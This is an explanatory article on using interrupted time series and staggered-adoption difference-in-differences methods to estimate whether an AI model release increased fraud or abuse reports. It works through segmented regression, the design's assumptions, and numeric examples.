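# Using interrupted time series to measure whether an AI model release changed misuse or harmful content

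## How an interrupted time series works and what it assumes

An interrupted time series (ITS) is a research design for estimating the effect of an event that happened on a known date. The analyst takes an outcome counted at regular intervals, fits a trend to the observations from before the event, projects that trend forward and compares the projection with the later observations. Epidemiologists have used the design on new vaccines, cycle-helmet laws, traffic speed zones and the global financial crisis. It also suits the question of whether an AI model's release caused a rise in reports of fraud or abuse in the following months.

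Comparing average misuse before and after a release cannot show whether the release changed it. If reports have been rising for years, the average after any date will exceed the average before it, even if nothing happened on that date. Comparing people who had the model with people who did not would be better, but after a public release there is often nobody without access. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, calls an event that reaches every unit at the same moment a universal treatment, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the starkest case. The main comparison left is with the outcome's own past.

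The interruption date is the date from which the analyst allows for a change in the outcome. The counterfactual is what the outcome would have been without the event. No one can observe it, so the analyst uses the projected trend in its place, and the estimate can be no better than that projection.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The outcome is monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events (heart attacks and related emergencies) over 59 months. Admissions had been rising before the ban, but in most months afterwards they were below the line projected from that earlier trend. The estimated drop was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7.5% to 13.6%.

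### Two lines and four coefficients

Most analysts get from the picture to a number with segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the interruption date and another to the months after it:

Y_t = b0 + b1·T + b2·X_t + b3·(T − T0)·X_t

Y_t is the outcome at time t, such as the number of reports in a month. T is the number of months since the series began, and T0 is the value of T at the interruption date. X_t is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The coefficient b0 is the level at the start of the series, and b1 is the old trend, measured as the change per month before the interruption. The level change, b2, is the immediate jump at the interruption date. The slope change, b3, is the new monthly trend minus the old one. Before the interruption, X_t is 0, so the last two terms are zero and the model is a straight line. Extending that line past T0 gives the counterfactual,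 and the estimated effect in any later month is b2 + b3·(T − T0).

Suppose a platform received 1,000 abuse reports in month 0, and the monthly count then rose by 20 a month. When a model came out in month 24, reports jumped 150 above the trend, then rose by 30 a month instead of 20. So b0 is 1,000, b1 is 20, b2 is 150 and b3 is 10. In month 36, the old trend would have produced 1,720 reports, but the platform received 1,990. The gap of 270 is the jump of 150 plus twelve months of the extra 10.

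The 2016 tutorial originally printed the equation with b3·T·X_t as its last term. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced T with (T − T0) in a corrigendum to their tutorial, because the old version could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Both versions draw the same two lines through the data, but in the old one b2 is the vertical distance between the lines at month 0, which requires extending the later line back to long before the event. The level change at the event is then b2 + b3·T0. For the platform above, the old equation would give a b2 of −90. An analyst who took that for the level change would conclude that the release had cut reports by 90, when they had actually jumped by 150.

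On real data, the slip can also make a clear result statistically insignificant. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (*Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, 2024) fitted both versions to the Italian smoking data, this time with a slope change included. The correct level change was a drop of 0.25 admissions per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.08 (p = 0.002). The old equation's b2 was similar, at −0.29, but its standard error was 0.22 (p = 0.18). The mistake is common in published studies. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (*Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, 2024) surveyed 153 studies of drug use published in 2021. Only 60 stated their regression model and interpreted its coefficients, and 15 studies misinterpreted the level change in this way.

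The choice of T0, the month the regression treats as time zero, can introduce a smaller error. *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, a blog post by the econometrics textbook author nickchk, simulates an unemployment rate that jumps by 10 percentage points and then falls steeply. With T0 set at the last month before the shock, as many textbooks advise, the estimated jump was 10.7, because the regression extended the post-shock trend back to a month before the shock. Subtracting the model's prediction for the last month before the shock from its prediction for the first month after it gave 9.97. The discrepancy grows with the steepness of the later trend and the length of each period, so it matters more for quarterly data than for monthly data.

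### Deciding what an effect would look like

The analyst has to specify what shape an effect would take before fitting a model. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate six candidates: a level change, a slope change, both together, a slope change after a lag, a temporary jump, and a temporary change of slope that settles at a new level. The choice should come from knowledge of the mechanism. For the smoking ban, the researchers expected an immediate drop because the acute effects of smoke on the heart fade soon after exposure ends. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome for this design because the delay between exposure and tumour is long and varies from person to person.

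The same reasoning works for AI. An image-editing button that a platform switches on for all its users in one day could plausibly produce a jump. A chatbot that fraudsters have to learn to use would more likely change the slope of the trend, perhaps after some months. Misuse driven by curiosity may rise briefly and then fade. These are guesses, but the later test is valuable because an analyst can make them before seeing the outcome.

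Choosing the shape of the effect after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely. When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% level still finds one 5% of the time, and six independent tests find at least one about 26% of the time. Tests of the six shapes are not independent, because they use the same data, so the real figure is between 5% and 26%. Trying several interruption dates or series lengths raises it further. Most researchers do not explain their choice. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 139 of the 153 studies used a level change and a slope change together, which is the default in most software examples and textbooks, and only 21 studies gave a reason for their choice of model.

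### Five conditions

The gap between the fitted lines can be read as the effect of a release only if five conditions hold, and we cannot confirm any of them from observations made after the release.

The old trend would have continued without the event. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, treat this as the central assumption of the design. They also rank ITS as arguably the next best thing to a randomised trial, a ranking that other researchers have tested against actual trials. Cho states the condition more exactly. Write Y(0) for the outcome without the event, M for everything the analyst has measured, the date included, and U for everything else that matters. The design then needs

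E[Y(0) | M, U] = E[Y(0) | M]

at every date, before and after. In words, once the analyst knows the date and the other measured variables, the unmeasured causes must not shift the expected outcome any further. Unmeasured causes can exist in any number. The danger lies in one that stood still for the whole earlier period and starts to move after the event, because nothing in the earlier data would reveal it. Cho's own application has an example. In 2008 the US Supreme Court's *Heller* ruling affected a handgun ban in Washington, D.C., and an analyst might want to credit the ruling with the gun purchases that followed, but after the election buyers also grew anxious about new restrictions. Such breaks become more likely the further the analyst looks ahead, so the first months after an event make for a more credible estimate than the third year. For AI this is awkward, since misuse may need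 a year or more to build up.

The method assumes that no other event moved the outcome at the same time. Such an event is a confounder if an analyst could mistake its influence for the effect. Slow changes, such as the ageing of a population, bias the estimate little because the fitted trend already contains them. Sudden changes, such as a new law, a police campaign or a rival company's release in the same month, can bias it much more. An analyst who has measured a confounder can add it to the regression as a variable. Sometimes the cleanest option is to leave out the affected months, as *Drug supply changes associated with a key policy on drug shortages* (2026) does with the first COVID-19 outbreak in China. The main defence against unmeasured confounders is a comparison series that is affected by the same background changes but not by the event.

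The method assumes that the outcome was measured in the same way throughout. A change in who reports, what counts or how people label it shifts the series even if behaviour stays the same. In the Italian data, for example, hospitals gradually adopted a new blood test for heart damage, troponin, from 2000, which may have changed how many coronary events doctors recorded. Cho's framework distinguishes random miscounting, which only adds noise, from a systematic shift in counting, which biases the estimate as a confounder would. Analysts can partly check for this problem by repeating the analysis on sources whose reporting did not change. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* (2026) found no significant change in monthly examinations at the start of the pandemic, either in the main analysis or in the 48 facilities that had reported consistently. If the two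 results had differed, a change in who was reporting would have been the first explanation to consider. This check requires data from individual sources, but many public statistics on cybercrime or online abuse are published as a single total.

An interrupted time series assumes that nobody reacted to the event in advance. If a platform tightens its filters a month before a release it knows is coming, the pre-release trend already contains some of the effect. Kontopantelis and colleagues met this problem when studying a British scheme that, from 2004, paid family doctors for reaching quality targets. Practices could see the proposed targets beforehand, so the researchers treated 2003–04 as a preparatory year and kept it separate from the earlier trend. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) offers the general remedy of moving the interruption date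 back to when somebody first proposed the change. It also describes a check in which analysts pretend the event happened earlier than it did and estimate an effect for the months between the false date and the true one. An effect in those months means that people were reacting early or that the trend is wrong. Statisticians call this a placebo test, meaning a test on a date or series where no effect should appear.

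An interrupted time series assumes that the analyst knows the date of the interruption. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) lists this assumption first and adds that the event must be permanent, meaning that a series stays in the post-event state once the event has reached it. A smoking ban meets both conditions. An AI model that people adopt over many months has a precise release date, but no precise date on which behaviour could change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues accept a gradual roll-out as long as its beginning and end are clear. The analyst can then model the transition as a slope.

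Kontopantelis and colleagues also list conditions that make the design unsuitable unless the analyst has the information to model them. These include trends that are not straight lines, interventions that arrive gradually or at several dates, outside influences that vary over time, and populations whose make-up changes. All of these can easily apply to an AI release.

### A straight line through a curve

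Even when a trend continues unchanged, an analyst can project it wrongly by assuming the wrong shape. Suppose an outcome starts at 1,000 in month 0 and grows by 2% a month for 48 months, and a release at the end of month 24 has no effect on it. To estimate the release's effect, an analyst fits a straight line to months 1 to 24. The line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in those months and, extended to month 48, reaches about 2,198. The outcome reaches 2,587, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the release raised it by 18%.

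| Month | True value | Projection of the line | False "effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,608 | 1,586 | 1% |
| 30 | 1,811 | 1,739 | 4% |
| 36 | 2,040 | 1,892 | 8% |
| 48 | 2,587 | 2,198 | 18% |

A segmented regression would put almost all of this error into the slope change. The best-fitting line through the first two years rises by 25.5 a month and the one through the next two by 41, so b3 is about 15.5 a month. An analyst would expect the same pattern if misuse of a new model were slowly spreading. Analysts usually read the slope-change term as an effect that changes over time, but *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) points out that "it could equally represent a non-linear trend".

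Taking logarithms fixes this example, because constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it can mislead when the outcome grows by a constant amount instead. If the outcome had gained 25 a month from the same start, it would stand at 1,600 at month 24, against 1,608 for the series that grows by 2%. The two series would never differ by as much as 3% over those two years, and an analyst would struggle to tell them apart given the ordinary noise of monthly counts. Yet a constant-percentage curve fitted to the steady series projects about 2,577 for month 48, when the true value is 2,200, so the analyst would report a 15% fall that never happened. The early data do little to show which shape is right, and a wrong choice can produce either a false rise or a false fall, depending on which shape the analyst picks.

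Ordinary confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, since they assume the chosen shape is correct. Cho proposes to measure it directly. Among all curves up to some limit of complexity that agree at every observation before the event, the extrapolation uncertainty at a given later date is the largest distance between any two. Gaussian process regression uses a whole family of curves instead of one best fit, and its intervals widen in step with this distance as the projection runs further from the data. This improves on a single line, but it accounts only for curves inside the chosen family. A new law in the month of the release would still bias the estimate, and the wider intervals would not reveal the bias.

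A longer series before the release helps reveal whether the trend is curved. Kontopantelis and colleagues note that an analyst with only two observations before the intervention cannot check whether the trend is straight, since a straight line fits any two points. Their simplest worked example has two, from 1998 and 2003, and annual statistics on online crime can provide almost as few. But if the trend five years ago has little to do with the trend just before the release, Lopez Bernal and colleagues prefer to inspect a plot and use only the part of the series that still applies.

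### Seasons and neighbouring months

Seasonality, a pattern that repeats with the calendar, can distort the result even when the trend has the right shape. If an analyst has three months of data after a late-November release, the whole after-period is winter, and any usual winter rise in fraud will look like an effect of the release. Analysts commonly correct for this by adding to the regression either a separate term for each calendar month or a pair of smooth waves with a yearly cycle. In the smoking-ban data, adding such waves changed the estimated drop only slightly, from 10.6% to 11.5%, but widened the confidence interval.

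Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring observations to resemble each other. If something unmeasured pushes reports up in March, some of it is usually still there in April. In the simplest version, the error in one month is a fraction ρ (rho) of the previous month's error plus fresh noise:

e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t

Autocorrelation means that the data contain less information than the number of observations suggests, though it does not make the estimate systematically too high or too low if the trend is right. For a simple average, 48 months with a ρ of 0.5 are worth about 16 independent months. A regression that treats all 48 as independent produces standard errors that are too small, so the analyst may mistake an ordinary run of high months for an effect. A related problem arises in regression discontinuity in time, a design in which economists use the date as a cut-off. Hausman and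 Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that ignoring the time-series properties of the data may bias the estimate itself, as may a difference between the short-run and long-run effects.

Analysts can allow for autocorrelation in several ways. Newey-West standard errors keep the lines fitted by ordinary least squares and change only the estimated uncertainty, using the correlation between residuals up to a chosen number of months apart. The Prais-Winsten method estimates ρ, subtracts that fraction of each month's value from the next month's, and refits the lines to the transformed data. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models describe each observation using earlier observations and earlier shocks, and can also handle seasonal patterns. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* (Schaffer, Dobbins and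 Pearson, 2021) recommends ARIMA models when segmented regression handles seasonality and autocorrelation poorly.

The number of reports in a month is a whole number and cannot fall below zero, but a fitted straight line can, and in the Bangladesh study some fitted values could do so in low months. A Poisson regression avoids this by modelling counts directly, and it normally expresses effects as percentages. It also assumes that the variance equals the expected count. Real counts usually vary more than that, which statisticians call over-dispersion, and one prolific offender who generates hundreds of reports in a month is enough to cause it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues correct for over-dispersion by scaling up the standard errors. In the smoking example, this widened the interval for the ratio of actual to expected admissions from 0.864 to 0.925 in the basic model to 0.839 to 0.953, which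 still indicates a clear drop.

The choice among these methods can affect the conclusion, as Bottomley and colleagues showed by reanalysing a study of a pneumonia vaccine in Kenya with 155 months of hospital admissions. The estimated reduction was 26% to 28% with every method, but the confidence intervals differed. The interval was 11.5% to 39.8% with ordinary least squares, which ignores autocorrelation, and −2.2% to 47.0% with Prais-Winsten, which is consistent with no effect.

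In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) asked how often this happens. They took a random sample of 200 public-health studies and recovered 190 of the series, mostly by reading points off published graphs. The median series had 41 points. They fitted the same segmented regression to each series with six methods: ordinary least squares, Newey-West, Prais-Winsten, ARIMA, and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) with and without an extra small-sample correction. REML estimates the size of the errors with less bias in small samples.

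The estimates hardly differed on average, but they could differ a great deal for individual series. Measured in units of each series' own scatter around its fitted lines, the median level change was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the method. The range that covered 95% of the differences between ordinary least squares and REML extended 1.1 units in either direction, nearly the size of a typical effect. Standard errors varied more, with those from ARIMA ranging from 61% smaller to 460% larger than those from Newey-West. Pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of the series. In 20% of the series, Newey-West found a significant level change where REML with its correction did not, and the reverse occurred in 1%.

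*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), a companion simulation study, helps show which side is right. It tested the methods on artificial series with known effects, 10,000 for each of 800 scenarios. Nearly all the methods gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when autocorrelation was present, and the 95% Newey-West intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Testing for autocorrelation first helps little. In simulated series with 48 observations and a true ρ of 0.2, the usual Durbin-Watson test detected it only 7% of the time. Turner, Forbes and colleagues prefer REML for series of 12 points or more and ordinary least squares for shorter ones. Bottomley and colleagues compared Prais-Winsten with Newey-West and a family of models close to ARIMA, and favour Prais-Winsten. Neither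 group recommends Newey-West, so a significant result that rests on it alone, in a series of a few dozen months, deserves some suspicion.

It matters when the analyst chose the method, because switching from one defensible method to another can change whether a result is statistically significant. In the hospital series on bleach cleaning and *C. difficile* infections that Turner and colleagues used to illustrate their simulation, the p-value for the level change ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method. A plan published in advance would show which method the researchers had meant to use, but none of the 200 studies in the sample of published work reported one. Researchers who publish a plan sometimes depart from it. In *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026) compared the protocols and published results of 44 ITS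 studies. The estimation method had changed in 10 studies and the effect measure in 11, in ways that could have affected the findings. Most researchers who made important changes gave no reason.

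## When many actors adopt a model at different times

The release of an AI model doesn't require anyone to use it. Some people try the model that day, others take a year to hear of it or find a use for it, and many never use it. Italy's smoking ban, by contrast, applied to every bar and restaurant from the same day. An analyst who puts a single break at the release date treats the release like the ban, as if everyone had to start using the model that day.

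A model may become available in stages. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three releases of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from early 2025, and two of them had no single release date. Developers could use preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before its full release on 5 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as a free experimental version with a usage cap, and later released a version without the cap.

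If each adopter has the same effect, the extra misuse t months after a release is a product:

E(t) = N · d · A(t)

An interrupted time series can at best recover E(t), the number of extra incidents a month caused by a model t months after its release. E(t) equals N × d × A(t), where N is the number of people or groups who might misuse the model, A(t) is the share of them using it at that point, and d is the number of extra incidents a month that each adopter causes. Different combinations of d and A(t) can produce the same E(t). Suppose there are 1,000 potential offenders, and abuse reports climb from 1,000 a month to 1,300 in the year after a release. All of the potential offenders may have adopted the model and added 0.3 reports a month each, or a tenth of them may have adopted it and added 3 each. In the first case the rise is over, but in the second, reports could in principle reach 4,000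 a month as the rest adopt the model.

The shape of the rise also does not distinguish gradual adoption from gradual learning. A steady climb over 12 months could occur because offenders adopt the model one after another and each gets its full benefit immediately, or because they all adopt it on the first day and slowly get better at using it.

### A slow uptake in the standard model

Suppose reports would have stayed at 1,000 a month without the release. Adoption rises evenly over 12 months, and the model adds 300 reports a month at full adoption, so it adds 25 in the first month, 50 in the second and 300 a month from the twelfth onwards. An analyst who fits a segmented regression with 24 months of post-release data gets a level change of about 85 reports and a slope change of about 11.7 reports a month.

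| Months after release | True gain | Gain on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 120 |
| 6 | 150 | 155 |
| 12 | 300 | 225 |
| 24 | 300 | 366 |
| 36 | 300 | 507 |

Neither coefficient describes what happened, because reports did not jump at the release and they stopped growing after a year. Extending the line to month 36 gives 507 extra reports a month instead of 300. The line's average over the 24 months is still correct, at 231 extra reports a month, because a least-squares line with its own level and slope always passes through the mean of its data. So if the earlier trend is sound, the analyst can report the average increase over the months observed and say little about the two coefficients.

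The coefficients also depend on how many months of data after the release the analyst includes. For the same release, 12 months of data give an estimated level change of zero and a slope change of 25 a month, while 36 months give a level change of 143 and a slope change of 6 a month. Analysts who fit the model correctly could report a slow-building effect, a mixed one or a mostly immediate one, depending on the period they chose.

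*The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to handle an intervention that arrives gradually. The analyst can fit a third line to the phase-in period or leave that period out. In the paper's example, a programme to improve ambulance care in England, leaving out the first 12 weeks did not change the conclusion. In the example above, leaving out the first 12 months gives the right answer, a level change of 300 and no slope change. Leaving out only the first three months gives a level change of about 132 and a slope change of about 9 a month, so both methods depend on knowing when adoption ended. Leaving out a year also discards the months in which the projected trend is most reliable.

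### Putting the adoption curve into the regression

An analyst can instead fit a curve. The ARIMA models that Schaffer and colleagues recommend for difficult series can include a transfer function, a formula for how an effect builds up or fades. In a common version, the effect is ω (omega) in the first month, and each later month adds a fixed fraction δ (delta) of what the previous month added, so the total levels off at ω/(1 − δ). If ω is 30 and δ is 0.9, the total reaches 215 in the twelfth month and approaches 300.

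This curve is steepest at the start. A technique that spreads by word of mouth is more likely to follow an S-shape, with few adopters at first, then a rush, then a plateau. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

E(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, r is the speed and m is the month in which the curve reaches half its ceiling. If there is a lag before anything happens, its length is a fourth parameter. All of these have to be estimated from the data, and early data barely constrain the ceiling. For example, one curve might have a ceiling of 300 and a midpoint in month 12, and another a ceiling of 3,000 and a midpoint about four and a half months later, both with r at 0.5. Over the first six months, they differ by less than one report a month. By month 24, the gain is 299 reports a month on the first curve and about 2,930 on the second.

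With a flexible curve, analysts can also mistake the effect of another event for an effect of the release. If a police force opens a new reporting website seven months after the release, a model that estimates both the lag and the speed of the effect from the data can fit the resulting rise very well as a delayed effect of the release. Schaffer and colleagues advise analysts to use their knowledge of the subject to set a plausible range of delays beforehand, and to estimate the delay from the data only within that range.

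The best remedy is to measure adoption separately, through surveys, downloads or usage records. The analyst can then replace the usual 0-or-1 variable with the adoption curve itself:

Y_t = b0 + b1·T + b2·A(t)

A(t) is zero before the release. In the worked example, b2 is exactly 300, the gain at full adoption, and the statistical model needs no separate slope change. If the source gives only the shape of the curve, as download counts would, the analyst cannot tell how much each adopter contributed. The general public's adoption curve may also be wrong for offenders.

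England's Licensing Act worked much like a model release. From 24 November 2005, it allowed pubs and other premises to sell alcohol later but did not require them to. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flexible Alcohol Trading Hours on Violence*, Humphreys, Eisner and Wiebe (2013) looked for an effect in 204 weeks of police records from Manchester. A separate study had found that 63% of premises changed their hours on the day the law took effect and another 15.6% did so later. Because the effect on violence could be sudden or gradual, they fitted models of both, and of a temporary effect. They found no change in overall violence. For weekend violence between 3 and 6 a.m., the gradual model gave an initial rise of 27.5%, growing to 36% by the end of the study.

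The early-morning result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tabulated twelve combinations of time slot and shape for weekend nights. Only this one showed a significant effect, and they found it when they moved the start of the effect by a week. The 36% is also hard to reproduce, because their formula for the eventual change, ω/(1 − δ), gives about 14% with the parameters they published. They knew roughly how adoption had gone, but used this only to justify trying several shapes. If they had entered the 63% and the later adopters as a curve, they would have had only one model to test.

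### How quickly people switch to a new model

Users adopt some AI models very quickly. Fradkin collected daily token usage for the three months to 11 April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. After each of the three releases studied, use of the new model jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept rising at a slower pace. An analyst could handle such a short transition by excluding a month of data.

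Fradkin's data come mostly from people who already used LLMs, through OpenRouter, a service built to make switching easy. OpenRouter has no data on people who use ChatGPT or other companies' own apps, and its traffic leans heavily towards programming and role-play with fictional characters. Token counts also measure the amount of use, so a few heavy users can make a curve jump before most people have tried the model. The data therefore support fast adoption of an upgrade by existing users, but provide little evidence about how long a fraudster who has never used an LLM takes to start.

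Existing users may adopt an upgrade within weeks, which suits an interrupted time series, but the upgrade may add little to what they could already do. The first model of its kind may add much more, but people have to discover its uses, and the effect may appear so slowly that it looks like an ordinary change of trend.

### The days around the release

When the trend is uncertain, an analyst can compare outcomes just before and just after the cut-off date, often using daily or hourly data. This design, which Hausman and Rapson reviewed, is called regression discontinuity in time. Slow-moving causes hardly change in a few days, so a sharp jump at the cut-off is good evidence of an effect.

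When adoption is slow, the series does not jump at release, because A(t) is close to zero at that point and so is the effect, however large it later becomes. In the worked example, average adoption over the two weeks after release is about 2%, which adds fewer than three reports to the roughly 460 expected at 1,000 a month. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 21. An analyst who found no jump would be correct, but could not conclude that the release was harmless.

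Widening the window to a year captures the effect, but the analyst then needs to know what the trend would have been over many months without the release, which is the problem the narrow window was meant to avoid. The design works best for a feature that a large share of a platform's users adopt within hours.

### Early adopters as a comparison group

Adoption at different times might seem to be an advantage. If some fraud groups started using a model in March and others in June, the June groups could show what would have happened to the March groups without it. Economists call this a staggered adoption design. It is a form of difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the exposed group. For years the standard tool was a regression with two-way fixed effects:

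Y_it = α_t + c_i + β·D_it + e_it

Y_it is the outcome for group i in period t. The term α_t accounts for whatever moves all groups in a period, c_i accounts for permanent differences between groups, and D_it is 1 once group i has adopted. Economists took β to be the average effect of adoption. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) found regressions with both period and group terms in a fifth of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012.

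They also showed that β can be negative when every effect is positive. Their example has two groups and three periods. Suppose the groups are fraud gangs that each run 10 scams a month without the model. Adoption adds 1 scam in a gang's first month with the model and 4 in its second. The early gang adopts in month 2 and the late gang in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
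| Early gang | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Late gang | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The three effects are 1, 4 and 1, so the true average is 2. The regression gives −0.5, which is the average of two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early gang gains 1 and the late gang gains nothing, so the difference is 1, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, the late gang gains 1 as it adopts, while the early gang gains 3 as it gets better at using the model. The difference is −2 because the regression subtracts the early gang's improvement as if it were a background trend.

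Also in 2018, the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon broke the regression down into such pairwise comparisons. The faulty one compares a late adopter with a group that already had the treatment in both periods. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls this the "forbidden comparison". It wouldn't bias the estimate if the effect were the same for every group in every period, but that is hard to believe for AI misuse, because the effect probably changes as users learn.

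Newer estimators leave the forbidden comparisons out. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, put all units that adopted in the same period, g, into one cohort and estimate a separate effect for each cohort in each later period, t. Without further adjustments, the estimate is

ATT(g, t) = (change in cohort g from g − 1 to t) − (change in non-adopters from g − 1 to t)

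The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average effect on those who adopted. The comparison group contains units that never adopt or, if every unit eventually adopts, units that have not adopted yet. The analyst can then average the separate effects by cohort, calendar date or time since adoption. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator measures the effect in the period when a group switches by comparing that group with groups whose status did not change.

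For the two gangs, both methods estimate an effect of 1 in month 2 but give no estimate for month 3, because every gang has the model by then. If a third gang never adopts and stays at 10 scams a month, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method recovers all three effects. Widespread adoption therefore removes the comparison groups needed to estimate the effect. Even when non-adopters remain, the method assumes that the groups would have followed parallel paths without the model. In Callaway and Sant'Anna's own application, on minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States, their test found evidence against the parallel-paths assumption. In their practitioners' guide, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) still warn that practice can be ad hoc once researchers go beyond two groups and two periods.

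All of these methods need each unit's adoption date, which researchers sometimes have. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studies open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The researchers could sort projects by the period in which they adopted it, and they used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator as one of three. Fraud gangs, however, keep no public record of their tools, and a monthly total of fraud reports does not identify the gangs.

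Guessing the adoption dates can make the estimates worse. Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025) show in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* that wrong dates bias the older regression even when the effect is constant, and bias the newer estimators too. Suppose investigators first notice AI-written messages from the early gang in month 3 and record that as its adoption month. Its scams rise by 3 between month 2 and month 3 relative to the gang that never adopts, so the estimated effect is 3. The true effect was 1 in the first month of use and 4 by month 3, so the estimate is wrong for both months.

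Augustin and colleagues offer corrections, but the analyst needs to know when the misdating happened and how widespread it was, or to estimate this under further assumptions, such as that units of the same kind are equally likely to have the wrong date. They applied the method to a computer-based exam system in Indonesia that was meant to stop cheating, and estimated that about 15% of schools in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019 had changed their behaviour before officially adopting it. They could do this because they had test scores and an official adoption date for each school.

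### Adopters choose when to start

Even when the adoption dates are correct, it matters why each gang adopted when it did. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, proved that if adoption dates are random, even the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. But criminals don't adopt AI models at random. A gang may turn to a new model because banks have blocked its old scam, in which case its takings were already falling and might have recovered without the model. Another may adopt because it is expanding and needs help with the extra messages. The usual assumptions rule out both cases. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille state the condition as requiring that shocks to a group's outcome be unrelated to when it adopts.

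Those who expect the largest benefit may also start first, which Callaway and Sant'Anna call selective treatment timing. Their method handles this by keeping the cohorts separate, which is impossible with a single monthly total. In the earlier example, 1,000 offenders add 300 reports a month at full adoption. If the keenest 100 add 1.5 reports each and the other 900 add one-sixth of a report each, the total is up by 150 when the first 100 have adopted. An analyst who scales up from 10% adoption will predict a gain of 1,500, five times the actual 300. The simple product no longer holds because the effect per adopter, d, falls as adoption spreads.

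Actors can stop using a model after adopting it, but Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that a unit stays treated once treatment starts. Fradkin found that popular apps used several models at the same time, so even saying that an actor has adopted a particular model may be too simple.

It is much easier to find out when a model became available than when people started using it. If a company opens a model to some countries months before others, researchers can compare the countries without knowing who used it. However, offenders can disguise their location or target victims abroad, which can blur the differences between countries. The comparison also measures the effect of having access to the model rather than the effect of using it.

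### The effect of what?

People who ask whether a release increased misuse may mean any of three effects. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs the effect of making it available, averaged over everyone who could use it, including those who don't. A police force dealing with a gang that has started using the model may want the effect of use on that gang. A company whose rivals already sell similar models may want to know how much misuse its own release adds to what those models already enable.

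The effect of using a model can differ greatly from the effect of its release. Suppose a fraudster can write 100 convincing messages a day unaided, 180 with last year's model and 200 with the new one. Using the new model instead of none adds 100 messages a day. The new model's release adds only 20 if the fraudster was already using last year's model, and nothing if the fraudster never uses either.

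An interrupted time series of total reports comes closest to measuring the effect of a model's availability. Estimating the effect of its use requires dividing the extra reports by the number of adopters, which must be estimated from other data, and any error in that number changes the result. If the release led to 300 extra reports and 10% of 1,000 offenders adopted the model, each adopter added 3 reports on average. If 5% adopted it, each added 6, and if 20% did, each added 1.5. The division also assumes that the release affected reports only through the people who used the model, which would be false if news coverage made victims quicker to report.

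The projected pre-release trend is often the wrong counterfactual for estimating a new model's effect beyond that of existing models, because it reflects the older models' influence only as it had developed before the release. If offenders were still adopting last year's model at an increasing rate, an analyst who projects a straight line will attribute some of the resulting growth to the new model.

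OpenRouter usage data show that a new model can take use from older models or add to total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, Fradkin found that use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obviously fell, while use of other companies' models did not obviously change. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without a visible drop in the use of comparable models, which Fradkin interprets as market expansion. Fradkin notes that these comparisons assume the release did not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. That assumption is doubtful for Gemini, and if it is wrong, developers who moved to OpenRouter from another service would look like new demand.

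A count of scams written with one particular model starts at zero and can only rise after the model's release, even if scammers would otherwise have written every one of them with an older model. Total scams are a better outcome because they account for this replacement, though changes in the total are harder to attribute to the release.

A close substitute released soon afterwards further shrinks the effect of the first model. Suppose that, in the worked example, a rival was going to publish an equally useful model two months after the first release, and offenders would have adopted it at the same pace. Without the first release, the same rise would have begun two months later. The first release therefore adds 25 reports in its first month, 50 a month from the second to the twelfth, 25 in the thirteenth and none after that, a total of 600. A perfect interrupted time series would give an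 estimate of 5,550 extra reports over 24 months, because its counterfactual is that neither model was released.

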